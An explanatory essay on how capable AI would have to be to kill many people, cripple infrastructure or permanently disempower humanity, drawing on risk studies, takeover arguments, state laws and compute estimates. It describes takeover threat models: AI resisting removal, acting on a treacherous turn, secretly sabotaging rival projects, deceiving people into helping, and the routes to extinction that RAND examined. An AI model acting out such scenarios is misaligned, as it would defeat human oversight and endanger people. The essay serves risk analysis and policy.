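# How capable AI would have to be to kill many people, cripple infrastructure or permanently disempower humanity

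## The three outcomes and what a capability floor is

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will do harm on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity. Writers discuss at least three such outcomes. A mass-casualty event kills very many people, which can mean thousands, ten million or everyone. Crippling infrastructure means disabling power, communications, finance or other essential systems widely enough and for long enough to endanger a society. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses the ability to control its own future and cannot regain it, whether or not people survive.

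People disagree about how capable AI would have to be to bring about each of these outcomes. If the outcomes require very different levels of capability, the world could face AI-assisted mass killing years before any AI could take control. If the levels are similar, or if people can lose control to fairly modest systems, there may be no gap between the two.

The three outcomes can occur separately. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills ten million people. The system followed its users' instructions throughout, and the survivors still run their governments and can develop a vaccine. Despite the deaths, this disaster is recoverable because people still control their future and can rebuild.

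CyberChain Reaction, a scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux published in 2025, looks more like long disruption with few deaths. An AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically. People take the systems offline and the AI resists removal, but the infrastructure slowly recovers. Some patients would presumably die because hospitals slowed, but the main damage is to services.

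Humanity could also lose control without anyone dying. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they have some minimal concern for people, or because people have weapons and taking Earth wouldn't be worth the retaliation. People could live well in this future, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened. Bales concedes that some readers will refuse to call this disempowerment. He also mentions a case that is harder to dismiss, a mixed civilisation of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems have most of the control.

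### Severity and persistence

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, defines two scales that help to sort such cases. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which requires stopping both the AI from doing further damage and any process it has already started. If an AI released a virus, for example, operators might shut the AI down within an hour, but the virus would keep spreading.

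Persistence in this sense differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones where they lie. Whether a disaster is recoverable or a permanent loss depends on whether the damage can be repaired, since a short event can do irreparable damage and a full recovery can follow a long one.

To see what other writers mean by "loss of control", the Apollo team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 had enough detail for the team to estimate the outcome in dollars. They based six of those figures on existing estimates for similar events and roughly calculated the other six themselves. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two are engineered pandemics,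 two are disruptions of critical infrastructure, and the rest are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The estimated costs of the 12 scenarios run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so the team plotted them on a logarithmic scale. An event that costs D dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts $1 at zero and $550 trillion at 100. The $30 billion scenario scores about 71.

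The team then divided the scale into three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion and are easy to contain. The figure is a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation, and it scores about 62. A coding AI that wiped a production database against explicit instructions belongs here. None of the 12 scenarios does.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall here, CyberChain Reaction among them.
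- **Strict loss of control** covers damage that is total and permanent. The four extinction scenarios make up the whole of it.

The plot can't show whether the most severe disasters are also the most persistent, which limits its use for separating the outcomes. Persistence is hard to estimate in dollars, so the team used the same dollar figure for both scales, reasoning that severity and persistence are nearly equivalent for these 12 cases. As a result, every scenario sits on one diagonal line.

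The chart also leaves out human disempowerment, the outcome writers disagree about most. Stix and colleagues set it aside as too uncertain for their method. This is understandable, because a future in which people live comfortably under the rule of AI systems has no obvious price. Extinction is therefore the only kind of permanent loss on the chart. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, which reflects what writers have described in enough detail to cost, not which disasters are likelier. The team does not estimate likelihood.

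Their review of definitions shows disagreement about how capable AI must be for people to lose control of it. Some authors write as if this can happen only once AI is more intelligent than people, and others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether the loss is final. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which does not imply that the loss is permanent. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the Apollo team read, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as ASIS International summarises it, says that regaining control may be costly or may be impossible.

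Some definitions are looser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes AI that departs so far from its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results, which requires neither superhuman ability nor permanence. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level scale, and some limited options for containment remain even at the top level, where corrective measures no longer work.

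Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether loss of control requires superhuman AI, if only one of them includes that requirement in the definition. Permanent disempowerment is a narrower concept and more useful here, because it specifies how bad and how lasting the outcome is but leaves open what sort of AI could cause it.

### What it takes to disempower humanity

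Bales distinguishes three meanings of human disempowerment. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build good lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is closest to irreversible disenfranchisement, which can occur with or without the other two, as the galaxy example shows.

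Many writers on AI takeover argue that AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Bales points out that this doesn't show that people would lose power. The power that helps with almost any goal is *power to*, the capacity to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. Only *power over* others necessarily comes at someone's expense. An argument that infers the second kind of power from the first is invalid, and Bales offers two ways to repair it.

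One way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. For this to hold, AI must be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of ability, strong enough to control people but not so strong that it has no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. Whether such a zone exists is an open question. AI systems might also do better by trading with people than by forcing them, because force invites retaliation from people and whatever AI they still control.

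The other repair does not require such a zone. AI systems that gather land, energy and other resources for their own purposes could leave people with too little, whether or not people are useful or dangerous to them. This risk depends almost entirely on the scope of the systems' goals. A system asked for advice on a single stock trade needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, can always use more.

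Bales ends with ten claims that the case rests on. Four are about goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of those goals will be far-reaching, people will fail to make them compatible with human flourishing, and seeking power will help the systems achieve them. Three explain why the systems would succeed: they are much more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks, they outnumber people, and people voluntarily give them a great deal of power. The last three are about circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems gain their power in ways that deprive people of theirs. Humanity could lose radically without all ten being true, and the loss would not be certain even if they all were.

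Bales considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative and is sceptical of AI takeover. He adds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to gain extremely great power, which is different from being extremely capable. Only one of the three claims about success concerns how capable each system is, and it covers a range of relevant tasks, which is a lower bar than being better than people at nearly everything. Having many AI systems, and people handing authority to them, could make up some of the difference. The main schools of thought disagree about how much.

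### Why the floor moves

A capability floor is the lowest level of AI ability at which a particular harm becomes a realistic possibility, given the world's defences at the time. Two related concepts from writing on AI takeover are Kaj Sotala's "major strategic advantage", which is enough to endanger human society, and Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which is enough to dominate the world. AI companies set similar thresholds in their safety policies.

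The same AI can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so no harm has a single floor that could be given as a fixed score on some test. For example, an AI that can break into computers only through flaws for which a fix has been available for a month can do little to an electricity company that installs fixes within days. It can do a great deal to one that is years behind. The floor therefore rises or falls with the quality of the defences, even if the AI does not change. Defenders can also use AI themselves, and Bales notes that even systems less sophisticated than the attacker's could narrow the gap.

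Access matters as much as ability. Stix and colleagues at Apollo divide it into the setting and purpose of a deployment, the tools and resources the system can use, and the actions it is authorized to take. An AI that drafts advice for a grid engineer and an identical AI that can open the circuit breakers itself have the same ability, but only the second can cause a blackout directly. The team focused on access because researchers had not agreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, what those abilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access over time, which would lower the capability floor through the ordinary decisions of companies and governments.

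The number of copies also matters. A million systems of middling ability could overwhelm a society that one alone may not threaten, at least where the work divides up well or the copies can coordinate. They may not even need a common plan. Many systems could each take modest resources, and Bales compares them to locusts, which together can strip a region bare.

People can also lower the floor by helping the AI. Some will do so on purpose, and others will hand over authority because it saves effort or money. An AI that can persuade people to give it access does not need the skill to break in, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access than is safe.

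A capability floor measures only whether an AI could do the harm, not whether it would. An AI able to shut down a power grid might have no tendency to try, while a weaker one might try often and fail. An AI could also cause harm without a hostile aim. Stix and colleagues allow for plain malfunctions, which they think might still occur even if developers learned to give AI exactly the goals they intend.

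The capability floor is usually lower when a person uses AI to do harm, because the person supplies the intent. A would-be mass killer already has a motive, can act physically, and may have money and a laboratory, so the AI only has to supply the missing knowledge or skill. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would have to provide all of these itself and keep people from stopping it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report links loss of control to abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, neither of which an AI would need to help a poisoner.

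### Catastrophe in law

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, draws a similar line between people who use AI and AI that acts alone. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

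The incident must also take one of three forms. In the first, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition does not require proof of what the model was aiming at. Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, so the law focuses on what a model adds to sources such as the internet.

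New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, contains the same two numbers and three forms, and adds that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. Both states began with a higher threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft with a threshold of 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives 100 deaths or $1 billion for New York's earlier version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has since adopted a nearly identical definition, also effective on 1 January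 2027.

These thresholds are low compared with the outcomes considered here. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the legal threshold, and $1 billion is slightly below the Apollo team's lowest threshold for loss of control. An AI system could therefore cause a catastrophe in the legal sense while remaining far below the capability floor for crippling a country, let alone ruling one. A loss of control, however, might never meet the legal definition. If people gradually gave AI systems authority over their institutions, with no deaths or stolen property, no single incident would reach either threshold, even if people could never take that authority back.

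## The view that only permanent disempowerment needs broadly superhuman AI

Many people who worry about AI expect it to be able to help kill very large numbers of people, or bring down a power grid, well before it could take over the world. They can base this expectation on either of two claims. The weak claim is that permanently disempowering humanity requires more capable AI than mass killing or crippling infrastructure does. The strong claim is that permanent disempowerment is the only one of the three outcomes that requires broadly superhuman AI, meaning AI that surpasses the best people in nearly every field. The strong claim implies the weak one, but the weak one could be true without it, because takeover could be much harder than mass killing and still not require AI that is better than people at almost everything.

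The weak claim, that permanent disempowerment takes more capable AI than killing many people or crippling infrastructure, has plenty of support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what has to happen for a disaster to become a permanent loss: the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and survivors have to be unable to rebuild. Each step needs its own evidence, so it is easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could end humanity's control of its future. This is a point about proof, but each extra step is also something an AI might be unable to bring about, which is a reason to expect permanent disempowerment to require more capability.

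A physicist who blogs as titotal comes closer to stating the weak claim outright. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal expects that nearly all AI systems, even very general ones, couldn't conquer the world. In a comment on the post, titotal imagines an AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it.

Nobody seems to defend the strong claim in full. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, comes close. Its *AI takeover* defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses all humans in virtually every domain, and argues that a takeover attempt by such an AI would probably succeed and that the result would be permanent. This argument makes superintelligence sufficient for a takeover, but not necessary. Bales considers extreme power necessary for the most radical disempowerment, but he allows that several systems, each superhuman in a different domain,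 might cooperate to seize it without any one of them being superintelligent.

The closest thing to a defence of the strong claim is a comment under titotal's post. Another reader had listed eight abilities that would help a conqueror, including strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. The commenter replied that a conqueror would have to be close to the best in all eight, and later explained that this meant better than the vast majority of other agents, human or AI. This covers only half of the strong claim. The other half is that killing many people or crippling infrastructure would take less capable AI.

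The strong claim may seem familiar because the usual argument for worrying about AI begins with superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It assigns 14 chains from 12 speakers to one pattern, in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people, pursues goals that don't include them, and displaces or destroys them. Starting from superintelligence makes sense when considering the worst case, but it doesn't settle what a less capable system could do.

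People use the word "doom" loosely, which makes it harder to tell what they believe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. We can't tell how far they disagree without knowing which outcome each has in mind.

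### Winning once and staying in control

The main argument for the weak claim has five steps:

1. An attacker who wants to kill many people or disable a power grid has to succeed only once.
2. Many people and AI systems may try. Even if each attempt will probably fail, one of them may well succeed.
3. An AI that wants to disempower humanity has to overcome every government, army and rival AI that could stop it.
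4. It then has to stay in control through every later revolt, rival and malfunction, until people can no longer recover.
5. Beating everyone and staying on top takes more ability than succeeding once, so the floor for permanent disempowerment is higher.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty attempts at 10% each give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A ruler, however, has to keep control every year. If an AI does so with probability *s* each year, it lasts *t* years with probability *s*ᵗ. At 99% a year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

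| Chance of keeping control each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Both calculations use assumptions that favour the argument. The first treats the attempts as independent, but twenty attackers might all rely on the same weakness. If one security fix would stop them all, their combined chance of success could be little better than 10%. Defenders also learn. If the first attempt has a 10% chance and each failure halves the chance of the next, twenty attempts have about a 19% chance of producing a success, not 88%.

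AI systems trying to seize power could make many attempts too. If twenty systems each had a 10% chance of seizing power, the chance that at least one would initially succeed would also be 88%. The difference between destroying and ruling therefore has to come from how unlikely each takeover attempt is to succeed and how hard it is to keep control afterwards.

The second calculation assumes that the danger to the ruler never falls, but a real ruler would use its first years to disarm its opponents. If the annual risk of losing control began at 1% and halved every ten years, the AI would have about an 82% chance of keeping control forever. Most of the danger would come in the first few decades. The AI might not need to rule forever, because permanent disempowerment requires only that humanity never regains control. The disempowerment would still be permanent if the AI destroyed humanity's ability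 to recover and then broke down.

The argument still gives a good reason to accept the weak claim, that takeover is harder than a single act of destruction. It does not establish the strong claim, because step 5 shows only that a ruler needs more ability, which could mean much greater ability in a few fields.

### Two levels of advantage

The distinction between major and decisive strategic advantage in Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) makes the weak claim more precise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a decisive strategic advantage as one great enough for "complete world domination". Sotala considered a focus on decisive advantage too narrow, since an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate anyone. He defined a major strategic advantage as one great enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a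 risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

The threshold of ten million deaths is a convention, since killing eleven million people would hardly require a different kind of AI from killing nine million. It still separates whether an AI could do enormous damage from whether it could rule, two questions that people often treat as one.

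Both terms describe an advantage, so both depend on what everyone else has. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point against people who want their own country to reach advanced AI first. Very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but it might not if their systems are only slightly behind. Rivals could stay close by stealing the leading model.

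The same reasoning raises a problem for the strong claim, which compares AI only with people. The outcome of a conflict depends on how an AI compares with people and the AI they control. In the comments on *The bullseye framework*, titotal imagines a future in which every rogue AI faces a thousand equally powerful safe systems. A broadly superhuman AI would have no decisive advantage there, while a less capable AI might have one in a world with weaker defences.

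Some writers now define "decisive strategic advantage" to include permanence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term for the point at which the leading actor can maintain its lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global superiority. Bostrom's definition requires only that an AI be able to *achieve* domination, so an AI could meet it and still lose control a decade later. That would be a disaster, but not permanent disempowerment.

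### Striking early

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a blog summary of his chapter, Sotala explains why an AI planning a takeover might turn hostile long before it had a decisive advantage. Bostrom called this sudden change from cooperation to hostility a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. An AI that waited until it was almost certain to win would turn only after gaining a decisive advantage.

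Competition can give an AI reason to act early, even when it is likely to fail. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it acts today. Waiting a year would raise that to 15%, but there is an 80% chance that a rival will act first and shut it out. Its chance if it waits is therefore 15% of 20%, or 3%, so it does better by acting now, despite a 95% chance of failure. Some AI systems might act early only to gain enough independence to protect themselves from stronger systems, without trying to rule the world.

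Sotala calls one result "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many organisations build AI systems with aims that conflict with human values, and none of the systems is enormously capable. Each calculates that a stronger rival may soon appear, so several attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In this scenario, mass death comes before takeover partly because failed takeover attempts cause it.

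People disagree about what would happen next. titotal describes the same dynamic and is fairly optimistic about it. Each failed attack would be a "warning shot", after which governments would tighten security and monitoring and put more money into safety research, so a successful takeover would require a more capable AI after every failure. One reader objected that if an AI fails to destroy the world, people will simply build a more capable one. titotal replied that humanity wins if the difficulty of takeover rises faster than AI capability.

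Neither side can show which would rise faster. The optimistic case also assumes that the survivors could respond well, whereas Sotala warns that a disaster could weaken institutions and make the next failure worse. He and titotal agree that an AI that is unable to win could still kill many people in the attempt, which is some of the best support for the weak claim.

### Whether a ruler must be better at everything

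Sotala accepts that the levels differ but denies that the higher one requires superiority in every field. People worry about superintelligence because they assume it has whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, though it might be poor at many things and would not count as superintelligent. He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and expects that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and full superintelligence.

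Sotala admits that his list of abilities is incomplete. He mainly discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which he chose because they could do major damage. This makes them better evidence for the weak claim than against the strong one, since someone who can spread a disease cannot necessarily govern the survivors. Social manipulation is the most obviously useful of the three to a ruler. Sotala also observes that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, but this only shows how little intelligence mass killing might take, not how much is needed to rule afterwards.

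In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI does gain a decisive advantage with only a few abilities. It advises Google on strategy, and Google begins to follow its advice. The company grows more powerful and takes increasingly questionable actions, until society can no longer restrain it. Meanwhile, code written by the AI secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The AI never escapes and formally makes no decisions, but it controls the company in practice because its advice has always been good and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

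People who release an AI deliberately spare it the need for superhuman hacking skill, and Sotala suggests several motives for doing so:

- a company wants to make money or keep up with competitors
- a criminal or terrorist wants to cause harm
- someone believes on ethical grounds that the AI should be free
- its developers are confident that it is safe
- someone close to death has little to lose

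The best argument for the strong claim is that people resisting an AI's rule could choose where to fight it. If the AI were superb at hacking but poor at military planning, they could disconnect their computers and send soldiers. Any field in which it was weak would give them an opening. titotal adds that both people and complex programs tend to have flaws, especially outside the work they were selected for. The chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, but they didn't harm his chess. A developer would find the flaws that made an AI worse at its job, but might never find those that mattered only when it tried to conquer the world.

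This shows that a ruler can't be hopeless at anything important, but not that it has to surpass the best people at everything, because it could get help. Human rulers don't surpass all their subjects at engineering, medicine and war. An AI could hire or deceive people with the skills it lacked, or work with other AI systems. titotal expects the best AI to be a team of specialists under a manager that need not be especially clever, just as a relay team of a runner, a cyclist and a swimmer would beat the best triathlete. Such a team could be superhuman in almost every field even if no single member was. Whether it would satisfy the strong claim depends on whether the team counts as one AI.

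The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a popular comparison for AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) treats them, along with the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean, as cases in which small groups quickly gained control of large territories. The Spaniards were not better than the Aztecs at nearly everything, and most of Cortés's army were native allies. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Another serious weakness of the comparison is that the conquerors had the backing of European states and brought diseases that killed a large part of the population. Still, it counts against the assumption that conquest requires all-round superiority. Spanish rule in Mexico lasted three centuries but was not permanent.

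The reader who listed the eight abilities pointed out that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas a human specialist improves in one or two fields at a time. If AI abilities continue to rise together, the first AI with the skills for a takeover may also be superhuman in most other fields. The strong claim would then be roughly right about when takeover becomes possible, even though takeover wouldn't require most of that AI's abilities.

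### Intelligence, knowledge and access

The comparison with people also leaves out access. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) divides an agent's effect on the world into intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C), where control means the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. He scores each from 0 to 1 and summarises the agent's effect as IKC + KC + C. An agent with no control therefore scores zero however intelligent it is, while one with full control and knowledge but no intelligence scores two out of a possible three.

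Luuk chose the formula to express his view of how the three factors interact, so those scores are not measurements. His view is plausible, at least for destruction. One of his cases, which he calls a "disaster waiting to happen", is a system that can already cause a catastrophe and is protected only by a narrow set of permissions. Anyone who obtains those permissions can cause the catastrophe, and further intelligence adds little.

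Taking over the world might require new physical technology, and the experiments needed to develop it would slow even a superhuman AI. In Luuk's model, an agent tests ideas one at a time. It picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, the chance that a test is useful is β + (1 − β)*r*. When one idea in ten is productive, a superhuman agent with β = 0.9 makes progress 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, times as fast as an ordinary agent with β = 0.1. This ratio rises as productive ideas become rarer, but it cannot exceed nine.

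That limit follows from how Luuk set up the model. He caps intelligence at always choosing the best idea and makes each test take the same time for every agent. A real AI might run thousands of tests at once or invent quicker ones. The model is more useful for showing how much slow tests delay an agent. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital work, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. titotal likewise expects any plan for world domination to involve trial and error, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives people a chance to notice.

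How capable an AI would have to be to take over depends a good deal on the route. It would have to be highly capable to develop new weapons in secret, but could be much less capable if people had already given it control of the systems it needs.

### Killing everyone

Extinction is a hard case for the weak claim because it is both the largest possible mass-casualty event and a permanent loss. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a global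 catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

The team examined scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, because there are so many people living in so many places.

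Extinction by disease was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people, and one that killed all but one person in a million would leave about 8,000. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Many communities would also isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

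The heating scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the team concluded that mass production of far more powerful greenhouse gases could. They called this a true extinction threat, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

In any of the three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need all of the following:

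- the aim of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The first requirement is a goal, and the other three are mostly about access, persuasion and independence. None of them amounts to being better than people in nearly every field, so the study doesn't support the strong claim. It does show that the requirements depend on how many people are killed. An AI could cause ten million deaths without meeting the fourth requirement, because it would not have to keep working after society had collapsed.

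The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, published a critical reply the following month. It objected first that a very advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers had thought of. This is a fair objection to any confident claim of safety. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions the possibility that highly destructive ideas are available to minds "only mildly beyond our own", in which case the capability needed to cause extinction could be lower than RAND's scenarios suggest. But nobody can test this possibility, and by itself it doesn't establish how much capability is needed.

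The Observatory mainly objected that an AI could take over without killing everyone, and that once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Its example was the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. On this view, an AI would need much less capability to take control than to kill everyone directly.

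If that is right, killing ten million people might take the least ability, ruling the world might take more, and killing everyone without first ruling the world might take the most. The weak claim would then hold for mass killing short of extinction, but not for extinction.

The Dutch example supports this less well than it first appears. The deadly bombing of Rotterdam forced the final surrender, but it came on the fifth day of an invasion, when a large army was already inside the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. German control also lasted only five years, until the Allies defeated Germany. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside enemy to remove it, so its rule might last longer, but the Dutch example isn't evidence that it would.

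RAND's four requirements make the reply stronger. An AI that already ruled the world would meet one of them, control of physical systems, and would have much less need for another, the ability to deceive people. It would still need the goal of causing extinction and the ability to survive without human workers. It could spend decades replacing those workers with machines, but only if it stayed in power throughout. If its chance of staying in power were 99% a year, as assumed earlier, it would have about a 61% chance of completing a 50-year programme.

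An AI could therefore cause extinction at its leisure only if its takeover lasted, and the Observatory gave little evidence about how capable an AI would have to be to achieve that. RAND gave none, because its team asked only about extinction. An AI that never acquired the aim of killing people, which is RAND's first requirement, could still take control and leave humanity alive but permanently disempowered.

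## The view that AI at human level could take control through numbers

AI that is no better than a skilled person at any task might still overpower humanity if there were enough of it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. By defeat he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He supposes that AI systems join forces against people, for whatever reason, and considers who would win. He doesn't argue in the post that they would want to do this.

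### Counting the copies

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained a human-level AI could use the same computers to run a very large number of copies.

To estimate how many, Karnofsky used Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of human-like AI partly from comparisons with the brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. The number that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took 100 days, the same computers could run over a billion copies at once.

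Three hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the size of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks their population could quickly grow to billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

Karnofsky supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He generously assumed that running it would take about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it would use about ten times the computation she expected to be available that year. Using her figures for both cuts the result to about 3 million. He points out that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his case, but human-level AI would then arrive later.

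### What today's computers could run

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Karnofsky assumed 2,000 times as much. Today's models also need much less computation to run than he assumed, at least on the tasks they can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce each token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

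It is harder to say how many tokens make a day's human work. Epoch tried two methods. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so matching a working day would take 800,000 to 8 million. Taking 300 billion FLOP per token, Karnofsky's sum now comes out like this:

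| Training run | Cost of running one copy | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky's assumption) | 10¹⁴ FLOP a second | about 300 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10¹⁴ FLOP a second | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 240,000 GPT-5 tokens a day | about 19 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 800,000 to 8 million GPT-5 tokens a day | 0.6 to 6 million |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they combine one company's training run with another company's running costs. They still suggest millions of copies rather than hundreds of millions.

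Epoch AI reached a similar figure by a different method. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and concluded that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These are equivalent to human workers only on tasks that AI can already do, so they couldn't replace 7 million employees, whose jobs include much that AI can't do.

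*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. The blogger assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens a second, about 12 times the human thinking speed that Epoch used. A count of AI workers therefore means little without the output assumed for each one.

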